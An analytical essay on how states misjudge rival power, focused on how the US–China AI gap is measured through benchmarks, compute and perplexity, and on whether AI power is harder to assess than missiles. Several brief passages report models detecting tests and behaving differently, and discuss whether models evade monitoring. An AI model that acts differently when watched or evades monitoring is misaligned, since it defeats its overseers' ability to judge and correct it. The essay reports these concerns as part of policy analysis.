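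A more serious limit for the study of misjudged power is that both experiments gave every player the true present and future odds. They therefore leave out the step that officials got wrong over the missile gap and Iraq, which was estimating how fast a rival was growing. The results still help show what follows from a wrong estimate, because a declining player who believed a false forecast would face the same choice as one who had received a true one, and should fight about as often. An experiment on the error itself would have to give players forecasts that are sometimes wrong, and perhaps let them pay for better ones.

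### Estimating what leaders believed

Statistical studies of war usually start from a table with one row for each pair of states in each year. *Commitment Problems*, a textbook chapter, builds such a table for 1816 to 2010. It keeps only pairs with a reasonable chance of fighting, in which at least one state was a major power or the two were close together. It also includes years when a pair did not fight each other, such as 1900 for Britain and the United States.

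Researchers use a proxy for what each government thought of the other's strength, meaning something measurable that should rise and fall with those beliefs. They do this because the data do not record the beliefs themselves, and no archive could supply them for thousands of pairs of governments.

*Information, Power, and War* (Reed 2003) uses the observable balance of power as a proxy for uncertainty, on the theory that hidden information is greatest when two states are about equally powerful. A hypothetical example shows why this is plausible. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two armies' combined strength, and A's troops may be anywhere from 20% worse to 25% better than they look. If A has ten times as many troops as B, A's chance of winning is between 0.89 and 0.93, so learning the troops' true quality would barely change B's estimate. If the armies are the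 same size, A's chance is between 0.44 and 0.56, a range about three times as wide.

Reed finds that military conflict becomes more likely as states approach equality in power. Private information is one possible reason, but a rising state also has to reach equality before overtaking a rival, so the commitment problem could produce the same pattern. Equality is also a proxy that doesn't separate private information from shared ignorance, and shared ignorance may make states more careful.

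Secret alliances are a better proxy for private information. A state with a secret ally knows that it is stronger than its rival thinks, and researchers can find the treaty in the archives decades later. In the earlier example of B's gamble, A's chance of winning might be 0.6 alone and 0.8 with an ally that B doesn't know about. Bas and Schub used such treaties in a second article from 2016, *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict*. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, they conclude that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities exceed what its opponent expects, and that mutual optimism is a significant factor in conflict.

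This supports Slantchev and Tarar's view that secrecy can produce such wars without any bias, although a treaty cannot show that both sides were still optimistic when the fighting began. Governments may also sign secret treaties because they already expect a war, in which case the alliance and the war have a common cause and the secrecy may have contributed little. Most military secrets, such as the quality of the Japanese army in 1904, never appear in a treaty.

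Preventive war is harder to study this way because it depends on how strong leaders expected a rival to become. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) therefore built a statistical model to forecast power and used its forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. They found that when one state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, the other state in the pair is more likely to start a war against it.

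This pattern, found in real wars, is what the commitment problem predicts. But that interpretation assumes that leaders' forecasts roughly matched the model's. The assumption may hold for Germany in 1914, since Russia's growth was real and visible. It is doubtful where governments badly misjudged the future. In 2002 American officials expected Iraq to get a nuclear bomb, but a forecast based on measured power would probably have shown a poor country under sanctions. The invasion would then appear in the data as a war without an expected power shift, although fear of one was among its main causes.

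The expectation of war may also cause a power shift. A government that expects a war will build up its forces, and its rival may attack because of the quarrel that prompted the build-up, which makes the build-up look like the cause. Statistics on wars that happened can also understate the effect of power shifts if, as Debs and Monteiro argue, the threat of preventive war deters states from arming where a rival can see it. The data then contain neither a power shift nor a war, even though the threat decided the outcome.

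War is so rare that even a factor that reliably and greatly raises its risk can leave it unlikely. If some change doubles the yearly risk of war between two states from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a government that treats every growing rival as a likely enemy will still be wrong almost every time.

The number of rows also exaggerates how much evidence there is about great powers. The First World War alone put Germany and Austria-Hungary at war with Russia, France and Britain, which makes six pairs of states at war, but these came from a single crisis and not from six separate decisions. Most of the other rows describe smaller states or years in which little changed. A result that holds across all of them may be weak evidence about two nuclear powers, which have fought each other rarely and never on a large scale.

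### How well steel and soldiers measure power

Many statistical studies need a measure of strength, and the most common is the national capabilities index. A state's score is its average share of the world total across six measures: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. To compare two states, researchers divide one state's score by the sum of both scores, which gives the capability ratio. A state with a score of 18% facing one with a score of 12% has a ratio of 0.6.

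This treats a million more city dwellers, or a few million more tonnes of steel, as worth the same in every war and every century. Some of the underlying figures are also shaky. Only 44% of the iron and steel figures come directly from a source, and those for soldiers and military spending have no quality grade. Because the scores are shares of a world total, a state's score can also change when new states enter the data, even if its own army and factories have not changed.

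The errors can be large enough to change which state looks stronger. Wohlforth's correction for Russia before 1914 moves eight percentage points of world power from Russia to Germany. The same correction would change the two states' shares from 18% and 12% to 10% and 20%, and the first state's share of their combined power would fall from 0.6 to 0.33.

The index is misleading about Russia largely because it counts people as strength even if the state can barely feed them. Gross domestic product (GDP) partly avoids this problem. *The Balance of Power and War*, another textbook chapter, also describes a 2020 proposal by Anders, Fariss and Markowitz to subtract from GDP the cost of keeping the population at bare subsistence. The remainder is closer to what a government could spend on an army, but it doesn't measure how well the army would fight.

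A good measure of military power should help predict how disputes end. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested the capability ratio on militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars, and found it "barely better than random guessing". They then used machine learning to build a new measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, from the same underlying data. It predicts outcomes roughly ten times better.

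The improvement shows that much of the old index's failure came from averaging the figures on steel, energy and troops, which contained more information about who would win than an average could capture. The new score may still predict disputes poorly, because ten times a very small improvement on guessing can still be small.

A government in 1914 could not have extracted this information from the figures either. It had no record of later disputes from which to learn how much each figure mattered, and no computer to do the analysis. Industrial power was therefore harder to judge from a table of steel output than is usually assumed, which matters for any claim that AI has made power newly hard to judge.

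The choice of measure can also change a study's conclusion. Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study by Reed and others and reached a contrary conclusion. Some of the index's errors are random, and random errors usually hide a real relationship rather than create a false one, so Reed's finding about equal states could be stronger than it looks. But the index also consistently overrates populous, poor countries. If those countries tend to have more or fewer disputes than others, the index can produce a pattern unrelated to the balance of power.

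The predictions may be poor partly because of which disputes become militarised. A weak state with no offsetting advantage will usually give way before that happens, so those that stand firm are more likely to have something the figures miss, such as better troops, a helpful ally or more at stake. The capability ratio may therefore measure power in general better than it predicts the outcomes of these disputes, but these are the disputes in which a government most needs a good estimate. In 1904, Russia had far more people and soldiers than Japan, an advantage that was easy to measure, and its leaders expected to win the war they went on to lose.

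## Measuring the gap between American and Chinese AI

Analysts mostly compare American and Chinese AI by giving the same tests to both countries' AI models, the trained programs behind services such as ChatGPT, and counting correct answers. They use the results to estimate how many months the weaker models are behind. The estimates published in 2026 range from about three months to a year.

Leading Chinese companies often publish the trained parameters of their models, so anyone can download and test these open-weight models. The best American models are closed, so outsiders can send them questions but cannot inspect them. Analysts often estimate China's lag behind the United States by measuring how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. This estimate is rough because some open-weight models are American and a Chinese company may keep its best model private.

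### One model, several lags

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, which scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier.

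The lag was 52 days on 23 October, when customers could first use Moonshot's model over the internet, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). It had grown to 64 days by 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives, so analysts who pick different dates can honestly report anything from under two months to three months.

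The gap in points changed even more. On another Artificial Analysis index, Willison reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, because American companies had since released several new ones. A minister briefed in October would have heard that China had nearly caught up, and six weeks later that it was well behind.

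Other estimates cover different models and skills. The research group Epoch AI lists its measurements in *Open-weight models*. One of them, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and so did the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), examines a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Tarun Chhabra and Sasha Baker, the heads of national security policy at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave figures in the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think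 tank, and Stanford University's AI Index also provide estimates.

| Date | Source | What they compared | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | Index combining many tests | 4 months on average |
| Summer 2026 | Chhabra, Anthropic | Chinese and American models | Company's view, no method given | 6–9 months |
| Summer 2026 | Baker, OpenAI | Chinese and American models | "Best guess" | About 6 months |
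| September 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 and other open-weight models, hacking | Government tests | Strongest open-weight model so far |
| September 2026 | Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview, hacking | Company tests | About 5 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | Index of hacking tests | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | Artificial Analysis index | 3 months |
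| 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and closed models, hacking | Government tests | 4–7 months |
| 2026 | Center for a New American Security | Chinese and American models | Think tank's assessment | 3–12 months |
| 2026 | Stanford AI Index | Best Chinese and American models | Difference in scores | A few percentage points |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from measuring different things. Raschka's estimate of three months for general ability is compatible with Barry's six to seven months for hacking, because a country can be further behind in one than in the other. A company can also choose to make its model weak at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot did this before releasing the weights of its new model, by reducing the model's ability to write programs that break into computers.

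The gap of a few percentage points that Stanford measured is hard to convert into months. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of the MMLU test, on which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, only 1.5 points more than GPT-4o the year before. The highest possible honest score is about 93%, because some of the questions contain errors. Near that ceiling, a difference of a point or two can represent a year of progress.

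A lag measured in months also covers more ability when progress is faster. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so a four-month lag now covers nearly twice as much ability as it did then.

Some of the disagreement is real. Fasano and colleagues and Barry tested the same Chinese model on the same kind of skill, but Fasano and colleagues estimated a lag of about five months and Barry six to seven. This small difference became politically important in November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee, in a report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited the comparison with Mythos Preview and concluded that China could no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in hacking. Barry's estimate fits the old assumption. The committee's better argument is that even a steady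 lag gives little comfort now that anyone can download a model about as good at hacking as one Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release.

### What test scores leave out

All the measured lags compare released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company keeps its best model private for four months before release and a Chinese company does so for one month, the real lag is three months longer than the public one. Chinese companies may hold back more in future. The House committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would remove much of the evidence used in the table. A model built for the military might never appear in public tests.

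Developers can also tune a model for well-known tests, or let the questions leak into its training data. *How far behind are open models?* tries to correct for this by comparing nine public tests with eight whose questions are secret. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests but eight to ten months behind on the secret ones. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the secret tests may also cover harder skills. Still, the difference is a good reason to treat the shortest estimates of the lag as optimistic for China.

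The tests vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had reviewed eight tests, verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the rest. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes their scores a less reliable guide to their behavior in use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

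A test score also doesn't show where an ability came from. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Chhabra thinks the American lead would be closer to 18 months if Chinese companies did not distill American models. The House committee also finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities its developers extracted from American models, using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to gain access.

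Moonshot denies that this explains the success of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and credits its own design advances. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) adds in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after American companies strengthened their defences against copying. This is weak evidence, because Moonshot could have used answers collected earlier or got around the defences. But Chhabra did not explain how he arrived at 18 months, and Baker acknowledged that each company can see copying only on its own service.

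Whether China's AI abilities are copied or original hardly matters for today's gap, since a copied ability works just as well, but it matters a great deal for how the gap will change. Chhabra says that distillation always leaves the copier behind. On that view, if distillation explains most of China's progress, China cannot overtake the United States this way, and better defences against distillation would widen the American lead. If Chinese researchers' own methods explain most of the progress, China could draw level or move ahead. Two officials could therefore agree that China is three months behind and still disagree about whether a power shift is coming.

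### DeepSeek and Kimi K3

Chinese companies have twice surprised American observers by how close they came to American AI. American export controls had limited China's supply of advanced chips since 2022. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead. Then in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that Epoch AI described as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Within a week, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day.

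The scores were less surprising than the reaction suggests. DeepSeek's V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 points to 95.5 on a scale calculated by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Raschka finds that R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, had been only 71 days behind in July 2024. The news was that a Chinese company with limited access to chips had come so close at such a low cost.

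Some of the alarm was excessive. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. SemiAnalysis says that people rarely used R1 for real work.

Epoch AI measured China's average lag behind American AI at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Raschka puts its lag at release at 95 days. She Zongming writes that K3 cut the lag from more than a year to about four months, but anyone who trusted Epoch's measurements would already have expected a lag of roughly that length. The results on secret tests, however, gave sceptics a reasonable case for a longer one.

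Over the next two months OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released strong models, while new Chinese models attracted little attention. According to She Zongming, many people began to doubt that open-weight models could catch up, until K3.1 Pro appeared in October. Popular estimates of the lag had fallen from more than a year to four months and then partly risen again, while the measured lag had hardly changed. A government that relies on headlines could wrongly believe that a power shift had begun and ended within a few months.

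### Compute and perplexity as yardsticks

Chips seem easier to count than abilities are to measure. Companies train models on thousands of chips, in data centers that use a lot of electricity, so an outsider can try to estimate the compute behind a model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that the laws then planned in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that larger training runs would lead to more advanced AI. California's law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

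Training compute now looks less reliable as a yardstick. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that outsiders had usually overestimated the figure and that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than more compute. An earlier outside guess, in *My picture of the present in AI*, similarly put the share of algorithms at perhaps 60% or 80%.

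Outsiders who overestimate the compute used to train a model will underestimate its developer's algorithms. Epoch AI works out how much of AI's progress comes from better software by comparing models' abilities with their training compute. If outsiders believe a model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train when it took 10²⁶, the developer needed only a quarter of the compute they assume, and they wrongly credit the difference to chips. They will also expect too little of a rival that has few chips but good algorithms.

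Kaplan's disclosure covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. He also thinks compute may still be the most important resource in AI research. Companies need chips to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train the final model, and Chhabra notes that the leaders of China's AI companies complain of a chip shortage. The number of chips a country has may therefore be a poor guide to how good its models are today but a better guide to how fast they will improve.

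A better-informed guess about compute would not help much to verify an agreement to limit AI. The pseudonymous writer backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that if frontier models need so little compute, inspectors who watch only the largest chip clusters could miss such a model.

Two weeks earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had proposed another way to measure AI models, based on how well they predict text. The measure, perplexity, is lower for models that predict better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they have become better at understanding and monitoring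 their models.

Companies would first have to make their numbers comparable. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1/16. If one reads it as two tokens, each has a probability of 1/4 on average, for a perplexity of 4. If the other reads it as four tokens, each has a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. The second model looks better although both predicted the word equally well. Other companies also cannot test their models on the text OpenAI used, because it came from OpenAI's own code.

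Kaplan's main objection is that loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for things like solving problems and writing working code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index |
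|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored higher. Kaplan concludes that loss can indicate the least a model is able to do, but not the most.

Kaplan also thinks a loss limit would be easy to evade. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises his argument that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would have very high perplexity on ordinary text because it would give almost no probability to any word containing that letter. Fearon's incentive to misrepresent would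 then work in both directions, since a company wants its model to look strong when selling it but would want it to look weak when near a limit.

Kaplan's last objection is that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models act against their developers' intentions. He would also have outside auditors work inside the companies to track what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

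Despite its faults, OpenAI's data suggests a change in pretraining that outsiders had not been able to see. Cotra and Denain (2026), of the testing organisation METR, calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous years. Mowshowitz (2026) infers in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from improvements made after the pretraining stage, and that pretraining has since begun to improve again. The acceleration could partly be an artefact, since OpenAI used only a small amount of test text. If it is real, OpenAI's rivals could see its models getting better for nine months without knowing that the reason had changed. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the numbers would give competitors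 a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

### Who gains from a large gap and who from a small one

People who publish estimates of the gap often have a commercial or political interest in its size. A large lead helps American companies sell their models and helps officials argue that export controls have worked. It also makes a slowdown look less risky to people who think AI is advancing too fast. A small lead helps those who want lighter regulation, more public money or tougher action against China, as the missile gap helped the Air Force ask for missiles. The House committee uses the narrowing lead to argue for an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models and for penalties on copying.

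Chinese companies gain customers by appearing close to the frontier. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported allegations that influencers were paid to promote the model around its launch. Commentators also have an incentive to portray Chinese AI as close to the frontier. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) argues that the claim that China will certainly catch up spreads widely because it is a simple story.

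The same estimate can also be used to argue for or against export controls. The podcast's host, Colin Kahl, asked whether a gap of only six to nine months meant that the controls were futile. Chhabra replied that without them China might already be ahead. He also said that a lead of six to nine months was valuable, which is a reason to protect it, and that it could have been twice as long, which is a reason to stop distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both export controls and stopping distillation.

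This interest does not appear to have distorted Chhabra's estimate of the current gap much. His estimate of six to nine months and Baker's of six are close to the gap that Barry and the British institute measured for hacking, although longer than Raschka's figure for general ability. The interest could more easily affect the claims about what would have happened without distillation or export controls, because nobody can check those by testing existing models.

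## Whether AI power is harder to read than factories or missiles

In 2026, estimates of how far China trailed the United States in AI ranged from about three months to a year. That is a wide range, but American intelligence agencies did much worse at estimating Soviet missile numbers in the missile gap years. Still, those agencies could have learned a good deal about what the Soviet Union could destroy from a correct missile count, while a government can learn much less about who would win a war from correct AI test scores.

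"Reading" a rival's power therefore covers several different tasks, and AI does not make all of them harder.

| Question for a rival | Industrial power | Nuclear weapons and missiles | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it count the inputs? | Mostly: steel, energy and troops, with some shaky figures | Mostly: plants and launch sites are large and few, but spies can miss one | Partly: chips, data centers and power supply, but not algorithms |
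| Can it see or test the finished capability? | It can see the weapons, but not how well the army fights | It can detect bomb tests and photograph launchers | It can test released models, but not secret ones |
| How long from decision to use? | Years | About two years for more missiles, often longer for a first bomb | Years for data centers and chip factories, months for a model, perhaps hours for a new use of an old model |
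| How surely do inputs become military strength? | Loosely | Closely, once the bomb and the missile work | Nobody knows yet |
| Can it tell military use from civilian? | Easily for warships, less so for factories | Hardly for nuclear fuel, easily for missile silos | Hardly at all |
| How easily can others copy or steal it? | Slowly, because they need machines and skilled workers | They can steal a design, but must still make the fissile material | They can copy a model like any file, but need chips to run it |

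### Software without missile counts

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that AI is harder to assess than nuclear forces. Rivals can see and count nuclear hardware, but progress in AI lies in datasets, unpublished code and private computer clusters, and a developer can copy code, hide it or disclose only selected parts. Companies also do most of the leading work, and their plans may differ from their government's, so official statements are a weaker guide to what comes next.

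Missiles were also hard to assess at first. Kreps acknowledges that there was deep uncertainty from 1945 to 1962, and the United States could count Soviet missiles only once it had satellites to photograph them. Better methods of observation could make AI power easier to assess too, although algorithms can't be photographed.

AI power is also hard to read because civilian and military AI look alike. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sort technologies by how easily an observer can tell their civilian uses from their military ones, and by how widely armies and the economy use them. Wide use matters because inspectors who look at one application will also see many other things. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail when a technology is widely used and its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, a combination they call the "dead zone".

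Nuclear technology is outside the dead zone even though its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. It is outside because it has few uses, so an inspector at the plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why so many states have accepted nuclear inspections. Of the 24 weapons technologies they study, five have been in the dead zone at some point: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space technology. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement that limited one of them while it was in the dead zone, and it has serious verification problems.

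AI is not one of the 24, because the data set leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone in their 2025 essay, by analogy with the technologies they had studied. They suggest that an army could retrain a commercial drone system for battle in hours instead of months, and that a crewless warship need not look different from a cargo vessel.

The comparison is reasonable, but it is more relevant to arms control than to estimates of strength, because a government can often judge how strong a rival is without being able to verify a treaty. Motor vehicles, for example, are also in the dead zone, yet few historians would blame a war on uncertainty about a rival's vehicles.

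Technologies can also leave the dead zone or enter it. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but both still used the same rockets, and the same kind of launch pad, to launch satellites and test weapons, so the Americans demanded inspections. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s military missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open pads, so the United States dropped its demand and the two countries agreed on limits. Space technology, by contrast, entered the dead zone. Once spacecraft could dock with satellites to repair them, they could also wreck them, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

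Vaynman and Volpe hope that the leading AI states and companies will agree to make military AI recognisable, for example with digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks. The superpowers built silos to protect their missiles, and the silos made the missiles easier to identify as a side effect. A separate network might similarly protect an army's AI from hackers, but a watermark offers no protection, so states have less reason to adopt it and more reason to cheat.

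Even a government that could examine a rival's best model might not know how it would affect a war. Goldstein gives several reasons in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, though he is writing about wars between AI systems and people. There is no obvious way to turn a percentage of correct answers on a test into a chance of victory. Developers train models instead of programming each step, so they have little insight into how a model will approach a task, and it may behave differently in conditions it did not encounter in training. There has also never been a war between AI systems and people to learn from.

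Those reasons also apply to wars between states, but Goldstein's others do not. For example, he suggests that humans and AI systems might interpret the same evidence in incompatible ways, whereas American and Chinese officials have the same kind of minds and can read the same test results. Goldstein acknowledges that an outcome can be hard to predict even when the two sides agree about it. His argument therefore gives good reason to expect uncertainty between states, but weaker reason to expect mutual optimism. He also suggests that bluffing works better when nobody starts with a firm estimate, and this applies to governments too.

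Theft also makes AI power harder to judge. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, cites a RAND study which found that leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out skilled state hackers. A government that steals an American model learns exactly how good it is, so it can judge American strength more accurately. But other countries find the thief's strength harder to judge, because it grows without a new laboratory, training run or published result for them to observe. Brundage expects a thief to be limited mainly by how much computing power it has to adapt and run the stolen model.

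### What developers do not know about their own models

Even developers cannot fully predict what a new AI model will be able to do, so some of the uncertainty about AI does not come from private information. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used small models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, to forecast accurately how well GPT-4 would predict text. But the company could not forecast every skill. On one reasoning task, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

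Goldstein relies on research from 2022 in which some skills appeared suddenly as models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the task 35% of the time, and at 99% per step it does so 90% of the time. A developer who measures only completed tasks therefore sees a sudden jump where measuring single steps would show gradual progress.

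This makes some jumps easier for a developer to foresee, but they matter just as much to a rival. Breaking into a well-defended network takes many steps, and an attacker who fails at just one may still be outside. Gradual technical progress can therefore produce an abrupt power shift, the kind that is hardest to bargain over.

Before a company trains its next model, neither the company nor its rivals know exactly what the model will be able to do. Because they share this uncertainty, the rivals can't resolve it by spying on the company.

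But the two sides do not share this kind of ignorance for long. When training ends, the developer tests the model and learns what it can do, while the rival does not. The knowledge stays private until the developer releases the model or somebody leaks the results, and by then the developer may already be training another one. The danger depends on what the tests cost, as in the formal model by Gibilisco and colleagues. An ordinary programming test is so cheap that everyone can assume the developer has run it. Finding out what a model could do to a real air-defence network costs much more, and an outsider can only guess whether anyone has tried.

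Other unknowns will last for years. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists questions that national security officials need answered, including whether compute will decide national power and when AI will speed up military science. Even the limits of a finished model are hard to establish, because a model that fails a task may succeed if its developer pays for more time to reason.

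One example is submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which are safe only because they are hard to find. If AI made research on underwater sensing ten times faster from 2030, the next decade would produce a century's worth of progress. That would disrupt plans for submarines that navies are building now and expect to use for decades. Neither Washington nor Beijing can know whether this will happen.

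Estimates of AI power can differ widely because there is so little evidence to base them on. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. A government that believes the more dramatic forecasts about its rival may expect a power shift that isn't coming, and so be more tempted to launch a preventive attack.

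### What anyone can see or buy

Some parts of AI are very visible. A few companies dominate the supply of the specialised chips that leading models need: Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. The data centers that house the chips are hard to hide, and AI companies often announce them to attract investors. American analysts in the 1950s, by contrast, had to search a closed country for Soviet launch sites. Brundage says governments and companies can already make informed estimates of how much computing power their rivals have.

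AI companies also sell or release their models, so rival countries can test them. One of American AI companies' main complaints about Chinese developers is that they query American models too much, and Americans can download Chinese open-weight models and test them privately for as long as they like. No Soviet officer could try out a Minuteman missile, so in this respect AI is easier to assess than missiles were. However, the tests cover only what companies release, and Vaynman and Volpe warn that a visible commercial industry can serve as cover for military work.

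Political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a reason to expect plenty of warning of a shift in power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise when they spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through their whole economy, and that this matters more than inventing it first or leading the newest industry. The United States overtook Britain as it applied machine tools across many branches of manufacturing, although Germany led in chemicals. In the 1980s Japan led several electronics industries and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power, but the United States made wider use of computers.

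Such a process takes decades, because factories have to be rebuilt and many engineers trained. If AI follows the same pattern, a lead of a few months in the best model will matter little, and a real power shift would show up for years beforehand in productivity figures, university courses and company accounts. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe extend the argument to armed forces, expecting general-purpose technologies to have broad but delayed military effects. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues, comparing an army that cannot absorb AI to a person with a wired jaw in front of a feast.

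Ding's argument is strongest for economic power, where two centuries of history support it. It is weaker for hacking, because a small team with a good enough model could attack a power grid without waiting for the rest of the economy to change. AI is also spreading quickly. By early 2026, little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, about one person in ten worldwide used large AI models. Reorganising a factory or an army around AI is a bigger change than using a chatbot, but a government shouldn't count on having as much time as Britain had.

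The Japanese case also shows that public information does not prevent mistakes. Japan's memory chip sales were public, and the Americans who expected Japan to take over drew the wrong conclusion from accurate figures. Their mistake was misperception, not a failure of intelligence gathering.

### What inspectors would give away

Much of the remaining uncertainty about AI comes from private information, so states could in principle reduce it by showing each other what they have. A rival would not believe a statement alone but might believe the results of an inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why two states seldom allow inspections even when both would gain from limiting their arms.

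For a deal to work, the chance that inspectors detect cheating must be high enough to deter it. But they must not learn so much about a state that its rival would do better to break the deal and attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

The earlier hidden-arming example shows how what inspectors learn can prevent a deal. D and R are dividing prizes worth 200 in total, and R gains nothing from arming in secret once D can find more than 60% of secret programmes. Suppose inspectors could find 70%. R can get 70 by keeping them out, so a deal must leave it at least that much. D must get at least what it could win by attacking with the inspectors' knowledge, so no deal is possible if that is more than 130.

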